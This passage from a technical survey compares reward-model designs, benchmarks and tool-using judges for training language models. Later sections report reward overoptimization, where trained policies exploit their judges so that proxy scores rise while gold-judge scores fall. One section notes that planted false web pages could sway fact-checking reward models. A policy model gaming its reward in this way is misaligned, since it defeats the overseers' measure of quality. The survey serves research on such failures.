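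The results on mathematics were mixed. On 116 school problems that GPT-4o had failed to solve, the system was right only about 56% of the time, and the judge with the detailed prompt did better without tools. On RewardMATH, a set of 483 problems, the tools raised the same judge's accuracy from 87.9% to 92.6%.

On simple programming problems, the GPT-4 judges were already right more than 97% of the time without tools. Running code lowered their accuracy by up to 9 points, possibly because the code interpreter introduced errors of its own. On general chat and safety questions, the system fell back on the ordinary judge 74% of the time, and accuracy dropped by less than two points.

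GPT-4o did not improve notably on any dataset when given the same kinds of tools through OpenAI's standard interface, without the system's instructions about when and how to use them. With the detailed prompt, the model also failed more often to give its verdict in the required format. This agrees with Xu and colleagues' result for untrained Qwen3 models. Tools do little for a model that hasn't learned to use them or lacks a good procedure to follow.

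### Wrong or planted evidence

Themis's scores follow the tool's answer even when that answer is false, so a wrong search result can produce a wrong score. Findeis and colleagues' fact-checker relies on the language model alone to judge whether a web page is trustworthy, so someone who got a false page into the top search results could change which response wins.

Chen and colleagues' system avoids live search during training. For each training prompt, they fetched up to ten web pages in advance by searching for a reference answer, and discarded prompts with fewer than three usable pages. The policy can't influence which pages the checker uses, and nobody can change the evidence later by editing a website. But a false page already in the collection would still lead the checker to penalize correct answers. Irrelevant pages do less damage because they contradict nothing, so every response to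 the prompt gets a reward of 1 and the policy learns nothing from it.

Collecting pages for a reference answer has another weakness. If the policy makes a false claim about something the reference never mentions, the pages may not cover it, and the response will pass.

### Delay and cost

An ordinary scorer processes a response once. Themis can write up to 1,024 tokens before it scores a response, so scoring 16 responses could require about 16,000 generated tokens, twice the combined length of the responses if each has 500 tokens. Themis also has to wait for its tools, and Li and colleagues note that the delay depends on the network and on how fast each tool runs. Because tools can also fail, Li and colleagues randomly removed 1% of the tool results during training so that the model would learn to cope with missing ones.

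The extra time and computation matter more in reinforcement learning, which needs a reward for every sampled response. Chen and colleagues avoid waiting for web searches by fetching documents in advance, and they check the whole response in one pass instead of claim by claim. Their system is two to four times as fast as VeriScore, but it still runs four copies of a 32B model to train an 8B policy.

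Unit tests are easier to share across solutions. Ma and colleagues use the same 100 tests for all 100 solutions to a problem, so the model writes 100 tests rather than 10,000, although the computer still has to run every solution on every test. They also tried using more tests on problems that a small classifier predicted to be hard. With the same total computation, this improved results by at most about half a point.

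TIR-Judge was no slower than the judges Xu and colleagues compared it with, but those judges also write out their reasoning. A scalar head would be much faster than any of these judges.

### Needless calls

A judge that uses tools too often wastes time and, as the simple programming problems show, can lose accuracy. *AgentV-RL* and TIR-Judge both limit the judge to three tool calls per judgment. This limits the time spent on calls but doesn't train the judge to recognize when a call is worth making.

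*VeriCUA* (2026) trains a judge that assesses whether a software agent has completed a task on a computer. The judge learns to decide whether to give its verdict immediately or have a second model inspect the computer first. Its reward depends on both the verdict's accuracy and whether it requested an inspection, because accuracy alone would reward a correct verdict equally with or without one. The judge gets the lowest reward if it never reaches a verdict.

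A model may keep searching even after it rates its search results useless. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026), agents with 7 to 8 billion parameters rated the usefulness of their own search results while answering questions and verifying factual claims. After rating five results useless, they stopped searching and answered at most 3% of the time. A rule that forced them to stop improved their performance, especially on the factual claims, where even a guess is right half the time. These agents weren't reward models, but a reward model that checks facts has to make a similar decision about when to stop searching.

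### What a check leaves undecided

Several programs may pass the same tests, but some will be easier to read and maintain than others. A system that checks only correctness can't rank them. RewardAgent addresses this by including ArmoRM's score in its total. Chen and colleagues' binary reward has no such component, so it gives a thorough answer and a vague one the same reward if neither contains an error.

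Accuracy can also be the wrong criterion. Findeis and colleagues read 30 cases in which their system had used tools and chosen the wrong response. In nine, it had picked an unsuitable tool. For example, some prompts asked for something dangerous and the right response was a refusal, but the system checked the facts and preferred the more accurate answer. In 18 of the 30 cases, the ordinary judge, which had no tools, also chose the wrong response.

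A learned router chooses which check to run, and its mistakes can cancel the benefit of checking. With Llama 3 8B as its language model, RewardAgent was right on 52.9% of the JudgeBench questions. When Peng and colleagues bypassed the router and always ran the fact-checker, accuracy rose to 73.1%.

In *RLAR* (2026), the tools include existing reward models. A language model writes a Python script that loads a reward model and wraps it in a function that takes a prompt, a response and a reference answer. The system can then call the reward model like any other program.

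## Do benchmarks show that one design is more accurate?

Benchmark scores alone don't show that one design is more accurate. The highest-scoring open reward model is an ordinary scorer trained on comparisons, but it also had far more training data than most of its rivals. When researchers hold the backbone and the data fixed, the accuracy of designs that write no text usually differs by less than three percentage points. Using a different backbone or different data can change accuracy by about ten points.

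### How the benchmarks work

The original RewardBench (Lambert and colleagues, 2024) is now mostly of historical interest, because by 2025 the best models judged more than 95% of its pairs correctly. Wang, Zeng and colleagues note in *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) that a model can tell some of the mathematics pairs apart by format alone, because the chosen answers put the result in a box and the rejected ones put it after the heading "# Answer". The ranking also contained few independent tests of design, because 16 of the top 20 models shared a base model or had very similar training data, as Liu and colleagues found.

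| Benchmark | Size | Responses per prompt | Why one response counts as better |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 | 1,865 prompts | Usually 4 | It is correct, safe or on topic |
| RM-Bench | 1,327 prompts | 2, each in three styles | It lacks an error or handles a safety question properly |
| JudgeBench | 350 pairs | 2 | Its answer is correct |
| PPE Preference | 16,038 pairs | 2 | A person voted for it |
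| PPE Correctness | 2,555 prompts | 32 | Its answer is correct |

Malik and colleagues took about 70% of RewardBench 2's prompts from unreleased conversations between people and chatbots, so reward models are unlikely to have trained on them. The overall score is the unweighted average of the scores in six categories, which range from 102 to 495 prompts. Precise instruction following, with 160 prompts, therefore counts as much as the largest category, which tests whether a response stays on topic.

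RM-Bench tests whether a reward model can judge substance separately from style. For its chat prompts, GPT-4o wrote a correct response, and the developers made a wrong version by inserting an error, sometimes by changing a single word. Each response comes in a concise version, a longer version, and a longer version with headings and lists. A pair is easy if the correct response is more elaborate, normal if the styles match, and hard if the wrong response is more elaborate. A model that always chose the more elaborate response would get 100% of the easy pairs and none of the hard ones. The mix of subjects also matters, since 529 of the prompts are mathematics and only 129 are chat, according to *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026).

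JudgeBench pairs a correct answer with an incorrect one for difficult questions about general knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming. It is well suited to testing whether reasoning or tools help a judge, but it is small enough that an accuracy of 73% has a standard error of about 2.4 points.

Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE) has two parts. One records people's votes between chatbots, and the other uses questions with checkable answers from five existing tests. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) uses the first to measure agreement with people and the second to measure the ability to recognize correct answers. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) introduced PPE to predict training results better than RewardBench did. Among top models, RewardBench scores had become negatively correlated with those results.

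These benchmarks agree about which models are bad, but less about which good model is best. Malik and colleagues trained 17 scorers and found that their scores on RewardBench 2 had correlations of 0.89 to 0.97 with their scores on four other tests. But some of the 17 were deliberately bad, including one that scored 6% on RewardBench 2, and such extremes raise a correlation. Among 31 leading open models that Liu and colleagues compared, those that scored over 90% on RewardBench didn't consistently score higher on other benchmarks than those that scored about 80%.

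### Scoring a joint model on four responses

A scorer can rate each of RewardBench 2's four responses separately. A joint pairwise model reads only two at a time, so the tester has to combine its verdicts to choose among the four, and the method of combining them affects the result.

Suppose the model prefers the correct response to any wrong one 90% of the time, with independent errors. If the correct response must beat all three others, the model succeeds 0.9³ ≈ 73% of the time. In a knockout tournament, the correct response needs only two wins, so the model succeeds 81% of the time. A model that chose at random in every pair would succeed 12.5% of the time under the first rule and 25% under the second. A joint model's score therefore means little unless its developers state which rule they used.

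Language-model judges can avoid this problem by reading all four responses at once. Malik and colleagues tested each judge this way and also had it rate each response separately on a scale of 1 to 10, then reported the judge's better result. Separate ratings often tied, and a correct response that tied with one other for first place earned half a point.

The Ties category is harder to adapt because it measures the gaps between scores, and a joint model doesn't score responses individually. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) shows its judges four shuffled responses and leaves Ties out. The omission changes the comparison with published results. The 8B Llama version of Skywork-Reward-V2 leads LMUnit, a 72B generative model that checks responses against written criteria, by 84.1 to 82.1 on average with Ties and by 84.7 to 80.5 without it.

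### The standings

That Skywork model, released in July 2025, scored 96.4% on RewardBench, 84.1% on RewardBench 2, 92.8% on RM-Bench, 80.0% on JudgeBench, 77.3% on PPE Preference, 83.4% on PPE Correctness and 86.4% on RMB, a test of helpfulness and harmlessness. Liu and colleagues also trained an experimental version on additional comparisons that their filters had rejected, with the labels reversed. This version averaged 88.6% over the seven benchmarks, compared with 85.8% for the released model.

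The original version was still a leading model in 2026. In June, *Skill-RM* (2026) reported an average of 85.6% for this version on RewardBench 2, RM-Bench and JudgeBench, compared with 83.8% for Auto-Rubric, a 32B system that judges responses by written criteria, and 77.2% for the reasoning model RRM-32B. In September, *Patterning in Practice* (2026) used the Skywork series as its reference for strong results on RM-Bench.

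The 8B Llama version of the Skywork-Reward-V2 scorer averages 89.7% on RewardBench, RM-Bench and JudgeBench. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a lower average of 84.3% on the same benchmarks for a newer 8B hybrid, but calls it "state-of-the-art". The paper's comparison leaves out the Llama version and includes only Skywork-Reward-V2 scorers built on Qwen3.

The table lists strong examples of each design. The joint pairwise entry is the Fast-Slow model when it outputs a verdict without writing any reasoning.

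| Design | Model and date | Size | Training data | RewardBench 2 | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison-trained scorer | Skywork-Reward-V2, Llama, July 2025 | 8B | 26 million comparisons | 84.1 | 92.8 | 80.0 |
| Regression | Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, June 2024 | 340B | HelpSteer2 ratings | – | 69.5 | – |
| Ratings, then comparisons | Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B, October 2024 | 70B | HelpSteer2 ratings and comparisons | 76.7 | 72.2 | 65.8 |
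| Joint pairwise | Fast-Slow, direct verdict, 2026 | 8B | 20,000 comparisons | – | 80.3 | 65.1 |
| Generative | Fast-Slow, written reasoning, 2026 | 8B | 20,000 comparisons | – | 88.2 | 72.4 |
| Generative | Auto-Rubric, listed June 2026 | 32B | Criteria from HelpSteer3 | 82.3 | 88.1 | 80.9 |

On RewardBench 2, the best regression model in the standings of Malik and colleagues is a 27B quantile model, also at 76.7%.

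Small differences between JudgeBench scores can come from how the results are averaged. Liu and colleagues give the four subjects equal weight, whereas the Fast-Slow results roughly match an average that gives every pair equal weight. Weighting every pair equally lowers Skywork's score from 80.0% to 78.6%.

Scorers don't lead on every benchmark. On JudgeBench, they trail OpenAI's o3-mini, a general reasoning model from early 2025 that got 86.2% when it reasoned at length. Language models have become much better at reasoning since then, so the best current judges probably have a larger lead on questions like JudgeBench's.

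### Backbone, size and data

The models in the table differ more than fortyfold in size and more than a thousandfold in the amount of training data, so their ranking can't isolate the effect of design. The backbone also matters. Skywork trained its 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 and Llama 3.1 scorers with the same data and loss, but they averaged 79.3% and 85.8% over the seven benchmarks and differed by 10.2 points on RM-Bench. Malik and colleagues found a gap of 7.9 points on RewardBench 2 between scorers built on the plain and chat versions of one 8B Llama model.

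Larger scorers in the same model family are more accurate, but better data can outweigh size. Skywork's Qwen3 scorers averaged 70.9% with 0.6 billion parameters and 79.3% with 8 billion. The version with 1.7 billion parameters averaged 75.2%, beating the best earlier open scorer, which had 70 billion and averaged 73.8%.

More data doesn't help unless the labels are good. In an early version of the project, adding 12 million comparisons with their original labels didn't improve on the starting model, but adding curated comparisons did. Liu and colleagues also compared annotation methods. When annotators saw only the conversation and the two responses, their labels raised the average score by 0.4 points. When they also had guidelines, search engines, AI assistants and a way to run code, the gain was 3.2 points. Tools used in labeling can therefore improve even a scorer that doesn't call tools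 itself.

Training data can also greatly change how well a model resists the influence of style, even when the design stays the same. Wang and colleagues trained two scorers from the same 70B Llama model, one on comparisons of English responses and one on comparisons in 13 other languages. The two scorers were almost equally accurate on RM-Bench's normal pairs, at 85.7% and 85.4%. On the hard pairs, the English scorer got 71.1% and the multilingual one 80.0%.

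Malik and colleagues found that reward models slightly favor responses written by their own backbone, so a test with responses from only one model could help some reward models and hurt others. RewardBench 2 reduces this risk by using responses from 20 models.

The other is overlap between training data and test prompts. RM-Bench and PPE Correctness reuse prompts from public tests, and preference datasets may contain the same prompts. In HelpSteer2-Preference, removing 42 overlapping prompts lowered a RewardBench score by only 0.4 points, but Skywork's data is far larger and came from more than 40 public sources. Skywork's Llama scorer beat the best earlier open scorer in its comparison by 17.4 points on RM-Bench and by 7.4 on RewardBench 2, where most prompts were new. Overlap could explain part of the difference, but so could training data that taught the model to ignore style. Overlap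 is unlikely to explain everything, because the model also led on mostly new prompts.

### How large is the effect of design?

Several experiments described earlier held the backbone and most of the data fixed. The table compares their results with the effects of changing the backbone, size or data of an ordinary scorer.

| Change | Held fixed | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|
| Plain Bradley-Terry to regression (HelpSteer2-Preference) | 70B Llama, mostly the same responses | +1.5 on RewardBench |
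| Scaled Bradley-Terry to regression (HelpSteer2-Preference) | The same | +0.3 on RewardBench |
| Plain Bradley-Terry to joint pairwise (HelpSteer2-Preference) | 70B Llama, under 7,000 comparisons | −1.5 on RewardBench |
| Scorer to joint pairwise (Munos and colleagues) | 3B T5, 92,820 comparisons | About +2 on summaries |
| Scorer to joint pairwise (RLHF Workflow) | 8B Llama 3, same data | +2.4 on RewardBench |
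| Scorer to preference embedding (Huang and colleagues) | 2B or 8B, same data | +0.6 to +1.2 on RewardBench, 0 to +0.5 on RewardBench 2 |
| Qwen3 to Llama 3.1 | 8B scorer, 26 million comparisons | +5.9 on RewardBench 2, +10.2 on RM-Bench |
| 0.6B to 8B | Qwen3 scorer, 26 million comparisons | +16.9 on RewardBench 2, +8.2 on RM-Bench |
| Skywork's 2024 data to HelpSteer3's multilingual data | 70B Llama scorer | +8.8 on RM-Bench |

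The design effects are small and vary in direction. A joint model helped in two of the three experiments and hurt in the one with the least data. Most of these results come from the original RewardBench, where the top models have little room to improve, so the effects could be larger on harder tests. Even so, a developer who can make only one change will probably gain more from a better backbone or better labels than from replacing the scalar head.

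### HelpSteer3-Preference: the same data on different backbones

Writing text before judging may affect accuracy more. Specialists compared the 40,476 pairs of responses in HelpSteer3-Preference, which cover general topics, science, programming and 13 languages other than English. Wang and colleagues used these pairs to train both Bradley-Terry scorers and generative reward models. Each table cell gives the scorer's accuracy, then the generative model's.

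| Training data | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|
| All of HelpSteer3-Preference | 78.5 → 82.7 | 68.9 → 75.1 |
| English parts | 79.9 → 82.8 | 73.7 → 73.4 |
| Multilingual part | 82.4 → 84.2 | 69.4 → 72.3 |
| HelpSteer2-Preference | 77.3 → 81.7 | 68.6 → 72.0 |

The generative model does better in seven of the eight comparisons, but the two designs started from different models. The scorers were built on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, and the generative models on Llama-3.3-Nemotron-Super-49B, which NVIDIA had already trained to reason before answering. Wang and colleagues first tried to build the generative models on the 70B model too, but did not succeed.

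The experiment therefore can't show whether the gain comes from writing critiques or from a backbone that is better at reasoning. The results by subject fit either explanation. With the English data, accuracy on RM-Bench's mathematics rose from 84.5% to 92.7%, while safety stayed at 90.4% and chat fell from 75.4% to 73.6%. The comparison doesn't include a Bradley-Terry scorer built on the 49B model, which would help separate the two explanations. The generative model also needs over 100 times as much compute per judgment.

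### What two hybrids show about direct scoring

The Fast-Slow model of Wu and colleagues provides a closer comparison, because it uses the same weights to judge with and without written reasoning. The model reads two responses and immediately answers "A" or "B". If its confidence is low, the software adds the word "tie" to the prompt, and the model writes out its reasoning before deciding. This saves 22.5% of the tokens with almost no loss of accuracy.

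The 8B model was more accurate with written reasoning than with a direct verdict, by 4.4 points on RewardBench, 7.9 on RM-Bench and 7.3 on JudgeBench. Both modes used the same backbone and preference data, but the reasoning mode received extra reinforcement learning. On RM-Bench, the gain was 13.7 points in mathematics and 10.9 in code, but less than 1.5 in chat and safety. Each judgment took about 27 seconds with reasoning, compared with 0.12 seconds for a direct verdict.

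The direct verdict is a joint pairwise judgment, although the researchers call it "scalar-style". They didn't train a scalar scorer on the same 20,000 pairs. Their closest scalar baseline, Skywork's 8B Qwen3 scorer, beat the direct verdict on all three benchmarks, but it was trained on 1,300 times as many comparisons.

The direct verdict's one advantage was that style hardly affected it. Its accuracy was 79.4% on RM-Bench's easy pairs and 81.5% on the hard ones, while the Skywork scorer's accuracy fell from 91.9% to 70.1%. Reading the responses side by side may make it easier to ignore differences in style, but the training data could also be responsible.

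*Learning Latent Reasoning Traces for Scalar Reward Models End-to-End* (Lee, Bai and colleagues, 2026) compares the other hybrid, LatentRM, with other designs, including a scorer, all trained from the same 4B Qwen3 model on the same 43,201 prompts. In LatentRM, one copy of the model reads all the responses to a prompt and writes an evaluation. A second copy, with a scalar head, reads the responses and the evaluation and scores each response. Training rewards the first copy for evaluations that help the second predict the correct ranking.

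The first column of results gives Kendall's tau, which measures how well each model ranks responses from the same sources as its training data. Tau is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0 on average for a random one. The other columns give accuracy on unfamiliar benchmarks.

| Model | Familiar data | RM-Bench | RM-Bench, hard pairs | PPE Correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar scorer | 0.673 | 75.7 | 61.6 | 65.8 |
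| Generative, before training | 0.497 | 77.8 | 66.7 | 67.2 |
| Generative, trained | 0.588 | 81.3 | 75.9 | 64.0 |
| LatentRM | 0.712 | 82.8 | 81.3 | 72.1 |

The scorer ranked familiar responses better than the trained generative model but did worse on RM-Bench. The untrained model, prompted to act as a judge, beat the scorer on both unfamiliar benchmarks, RM-Bench and PPE Correctness. This suggests that the scorer had learned patterns specific to its training data. But the trained generative model scored 1.8 points below the scorer on PPE Correctness, so writing text doesn't guarantee better judgments on new questions.

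These differences don't isolate the effect of writing, because the scorer reads one response at a time while the other models read all of them together. Lee and colleagues also trained each model only once, so the smaller gaps could be due to chance.

More training data can make up for much of the scorer's weakness. Skywork's 4B Qwen3 scorer, which writes no text and was trained on 26 million comparisons, reached 81.6% on RM-Bench, close to LatentRM, and 74.7% on PPE Correctness, ahead of LatentRM. It isn't known whether LatentRM would keep an advantage if both were trained on as much data.

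## Does the choice of design change the model that is trained with it?

A reward model's design can change the policy trained on its scores, but the evidence doesn't show that one design is better for training in general. Two studies from 2026 compared judges that write out their reasoning with judges that answer immediately and reached opposite conclusions. Benchmark accuracy doesn't settle which design is better for training, because it predicts best-of-n results well but reinforcement learning results poorly.

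### Why accuracy on fixed pairs can mislead

A benchmark contains responses collected in advance, whereas a policy in training keeps generating new ones. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, trained five scorers, varying the share of training responses that came from the policy. The scorer trained on none of the policy's responses correctly ranked 76.2% of pairs from other models, but only 58.7% of pairs from the policy. The scorer trained only on the policy's responses correctly ranked 63.0% of pairs from other models and 66.0% of pairs from the policy.

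Training also amplifies the scorer's mistakes. If a scorer greatly overrates one response in a thousand, its accuracy on a benchmark hardly changes. But when the policy writes such a response during training, the high score makes similar responses more likely, and after enough updates the policy may write little else.

The spacing of the scores matters too, although accuracy depends only on their order. Suppose there are four possible responses to a prompt, and two scorers both rank them perfectly:

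| Response | Wide scorer | Narrow scorer |
|---|---|---|
| A (best) | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| B | 0.0 | 0.9 |
| C | −0.9 | 0.0 |
| D (worst) | −1.0 | −1.0 |

The policy starts by writing A half the time and B half the time, and almost never writes C or D. If p is the probability of A, basic reinforcement learning raises the log-odds of A at a rate proportional to

$$p\,(1-p)\,\big(r(A) - r(B)\big).$$

At the start, this is 0.25 with the wide scorer and 0.025 with the narrow one, so training with the narrow scorer takes ten times as many steps to reach any given p. If training also penalizes moving away from the original policy, the final policies differ too. With a penalty weight of 0.1, the policy ends up writing A more than 99.9% of the time with the wide scorer, but only 73% of the time with the narrow one.

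Both scorers use the whole range from −1 to 1, but most of the narrow scorer's range separates responses that the policy doesn't write. Best-of-n would return A with either scorer. The first GRPO updates would also be the same, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards within each group.

Razin and colleagues prove that low variance in the scores slows training, however accurate the scorer is. If V is the variance of the scores given to the policy's initial responses to a prompt, averaged over prompts, the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount grows at least in proportion to V^(−1/3), so cutting V by a factor of 1,000 raises this minimum time tenfold. They also prove, for a simplified kind of policy, that training with a perfectly accurate scorer can be arbitrarily slower than training with one that ranks almost every pair of responses wrongly.

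To test this, they treated ArmoRM's scores as the true reward and trained a policy with 2.8 billion parameters. Besides the five scorers, they made a sixth that kept ArmoRM's ranking exactly but put the scores closer together. After one pass over the prompts, the gain in true reward correlated at 0.83 with the variance of the scores and at −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own responses. An average of variance and accuracy had the strongest correlation, at 0.94. These figures come from only six scorers, one of them artificial, so they don't show that accuracy is harmful. In the first couple of passes, an imperfect scorer trained the policy faster than ArmoRM did. With enough training, though, the gains from imperfect scorers leveled off sooner and could reverse.

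*RewardAnything* (2025) lists high variance as an advantage of scoring each response alone. But variance also depends on factors other than design. The five trained scorers in Razin and colleagues' study all had the same design, yet their variances ranged from 0.31 to 0.63.

### What do benchmark scores predict?

A reward model's score on RewardBench 2 predicts well how it will perform in best-of-n sampling. Malik and colleagues had each of 113 reward models pick from 16 responses by Tulu 3 8B, an open model, to each prompt from seven tests. The average quality of the picks correlated at 0.87 with the reward models' benchmark scores.

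They then used 17 scorers to train the same model with PPO. The model averaged 54.1 on nine tests before training. The table groups the scorers by their backbone and by whether their training data included the kind of prompts used in PPO. The last two columns come from different sets of tests, so they can't be compared with each other.

| Scorers | Number | RewardBench 2 | After PPO | Best-of-16 |
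|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu backbone, matching prompts | 9 | 49.8–68.7 | 59.5–60.7 | 48.0–53.8 |
| The same, but inaccurate | 3 | 6.1–42.0 | 38.0–56.4 | 20.8–49.8 |
| Tulu backbone, other prompts | 2 | 65.6–66.7 | 57.0–58.5 | 49.2–50.0 |
| Llama chat backbone | 3 | 69.4–72.9 | 54.5–56.4 | 54.7–56.4 |

Very inaccurate scorers gave poor policies. Among the nine scorers in the first row, accuracy varied by 19 points, but the policies' scores after PPO varied by only 1.2. The most accurate of all 17 scorers, at 72.9, was also the best at picking from 16 responses, but PPO with it raised the policy's score only slightly, to 54.5. PPO with a scorer that had a Tulu backbone and an accuracy of just 49.8 raised the policy's score to 60.2.

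The Tulu and Llama chat models both descend from the same 8B Llama base model, so even a difference in the backbone's fine-tuning seems to matter. Weakening the penalty for drifting from the original policy didn't close the gap. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to copy a top scorer's recipe on their own backbone rather than download the scorer. They don't establish why lineage matters. A scorer may separate some policies' responses better than others', which would fit Razin and colleagues' theory. The experiments also cover only one starting policy.

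*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* had people judge policies trained with nine different reward models. Each reward model labeled responses to the same 8,000 prompts, and the researchers used each set of labels to train a copy of the 8B Llama 3.1 chat model with direct preference optimization. They put the copies on Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between anonymous answers, and collected 12,190 votes. The best copy was rated 1216 and the original model 1178, which means people would prefer the copy's answer about 55% of the time. Four of the nine copies rated slightly below the original, though within the margin of error. The largest reward model, Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, produced the lowest-rated copy, at 1172.

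A reward model's accuracy on human votes predicted these ratings better than its accuracy on questions with checkable answers. Its accuracy on the kinds of prompt where it did worst predicted them better than its average accuracy, with a correlation of up to 0.80. The researchers suggest that a policy can exploit a weakness in any one area.

Some experiments suggest that a scorer can be too accurate. In *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) saved copies of scorers at many points during training and used them to train small T5 models to answer factual questions. The best policies for relevance, factuality and completeness came from moderately accurate scorers. But the reward models that graded these policies were right only 70% to 78% of the time, about as often as the best scorers in the experiment. The best of many runs may also have used a moderately accurate scorer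 by chance, because there were more of those than of the most accurate ones.

The spread of rewards only partly explains this result. The best scorer for relevance gave more variable rewards than the most accurate scorer, as Razin and colleagues' theory would suggest, but the best scorer for factuality gave less variable rewards.

### How optimization turns gains into losses

Asking people to judge a policy at every stage of training would take too long. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, therefore let one reward model, the gold model, stand in for people. They optimized against a second reward model, the proxy, and measured how the gold score changed. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) gives their formula for reinforcement learning as

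$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})},$$

where R is the gain in the gold score and d measures how far the policy has moved from the original. For example, if α is 1 and β is 0.4, the gain peaks at 1.8 when d is about 4.5. It then falls, and by d = 12.2 it has disappeared, although the proxy score may still be rising.

Gao and colleagues found that both the gains and the losses from optimization occur at a larger divergence with reinforcement learning than with best-of-n. Penalizing divergence allowed higher proxy scores at a given divergence but did not measurably improve the gold score. Larger policies performed better overall, but gained less from optimization and peaked at about the same divergence as smaller ones.

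The constants α and β depend on the proxy's size and on how much data it trained on. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose a new law in which the amount of preference data is the central variable. The law accounts for 97% to 99% of the variation in their results, which came from a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. A comparison between designs therefore has to hold both proxy size and data fixed, or differences in those may explain the result.

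### Scores, ratings and pairwise judgments in training

The PPO experiments of Malik and colleagues can't show the effect of design, because all 17 scorers had a scalar head and were trained on comparisons. Chen and colleagues' scorers also shared one architecture. The nine reward models in the Chatbot Arena experiment differed in design, but also in size and training data.

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to a matched test of separate and joint judging. Its gold judge, OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, labeled data for two kinds of Qwen3 judge. The first rates a single response from 0 to 9, and the reward is the expected rating. The second picks the better of two responses, and the reward is a response's win rate against the rest of its group.

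When these judges answered without written reasoning, policies learned to exploit both kinds. The training judge's verdicts on the policies became more favorable while the gold judge's became less favorable. Larger rating judges delayed the decline, but even one with 14 billion parameters didn't prevent it. Training with the pairwise judge took about six times as long. The experiment doesn't show which kind of judge a policy exploits sooner, because Liu and colleagues tested pairwise judging with only one size of judge and one policy, and measured those results as wins against GPT-4o rather than as ratings.

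In Munos and colleagues' summarization experiment, a joint model did better than a scalar reward, but the experiment didn't control for the quality of the two reward models. Developers can also use both designs together. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes a chatbot system with a scorer and a joint model, both built from the same 70B Llama weights. The scorer supplies the rewards for reinforcement learning, and both models evaluate the finished policies, so it is harder for a policy to get a good evaluation by exploiting the scorer alone.

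The evidence on comparisons and ratings is also mixed. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) notes that when Christiano and colleagues trained Atari players, neither preferences nor regression on game scores consistently worked better. It also cites a study of mathematical reasoning in which training on pairs beat regression on numerical values. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, training on both kinds of label made scorers harder to exploit on unfamiliar prompts, though the joint scorer had more labels.

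*Pragma-VL* (2026) compares three arrangements of heads on a reward model for images and text, then trains a 7B policy with each. The version with parallel heads worked best. A version with separate heads for helpfulness and harmlessness, followed by a head that combines them, brought only small gains. The policy trained with the single-head version fell far below its starting level. Developers have trained good policies with single-head scorers since InstructGPT, so this failure may be due more to how that scorer was trained than to its design.

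*SHE* (2025) directly compares scalar and generative rewards on a narrow task, judging whether products match a search on a shopping site. On about 13,000 examples, the policy's F1 score, a measure of classification accuracy, was 77.04 without either reward model, 77.31 with a scalar one and 77.66 with a generative one. The sampling error with that many examples is around 0.4 points, so the 0.35-point gap between the two reward models could be chance.

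### Judges with and without written reasoning

Liu and colleagues got very different results when they trained judges to reason before rating a response. Policies trained with these judges kept scoring higher with the gold judge. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, found nearly the opposite for creative writing. They trained Qwen3 judges in pairs to compare two stories. One judge in each pair answered "A" or "B" at once, like a joint pairwise model, and the other reasoned first. The reasoning judges were more accurate on fixed pairs of stories at every size from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. But in seven of eight matched settings, training with the judge that answered at once produced the better policy.

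| | Liu and colleagues | Raychev and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Task | General instructions | Creative writing |
| Gold judge | gpt-oss-120b, which reasons first | A 32B Qwen3 model that answers at once |
| Training of the reasoning judges | Imitation of the gold judge's reasoning, then reinforcement learning | Reinforcement learning on the verdicts |
| Judges that trained better policies, according to the gold judge | Those that reason | Those that answer at once, in seven of eight settings |

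In both studies, the winning judges worked in the same way as the gold judge, which may be why they won. Raychev and colleagues say their gold judge and the judges that answer at once may share preferences left over from their original Qwen3 models. Liu and colleagues' results also suggest that resemblance to the gold judge matters. When they trained reasoning judges without having them imitate the gold judge's reasoning, policies exploited these judges much as they exploited judges that don't reason.

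This difference didn't show up in how often the judges agreed with the gold judge on fixed examples. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement, an 8B judge trained without imitation scored 86.0 and a 4B judge trained with imitation scored 85.9, but the gold judge rated highly only the policies trained with the 4B judge. A 14B judge without reasoning scored 87.8, or 89.7 when it also received written criteria, and policies exploited it in both cases.

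Raychev and colleagues computed Elo ratings for the policies from the gold judge's verdicts. At their peaks, policies trained with judges that answered immediately led those trained with reasoning judges by an average of 126 points, equivalent to winning about two thirds of comparisons. As training continued, they fell by an average of 60 points from their peak, compared with 130 for the other group. An 8B policy trained with a 4B reasoning judge peaked at about step 130 of 460. These figures suggest that the policies exploited the reasoning judges sooner, at least according to this gold judge. But the two kinds of judge were also trained by different methods, and the lead was statistically clear in only five of the eight settings.

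An earlier version of a reasoning judge can train a stronger policy than the finished one. A 4B judge was 79.2% accurate after 250 training steps and 82.3% accurate after 300, but the step-250 version trained the stronger policy. For judges that answered without reasoning first, increasing the judge's size up to 14B parameters kept improving the results with a 4B policy.

### Do the gains survive other judges and a correction for length?

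The advantage in Raychev and colleagues' study did not clearly hold up when a different model judged the results. They had a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters compare the best policies in two of the settings. It chose those trained with immediate answers in 42 of 80 comparisons, close to an even split. Policies could also get high ratings despite a lack of variety. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the policy trained with immediate answers had the same opening line.

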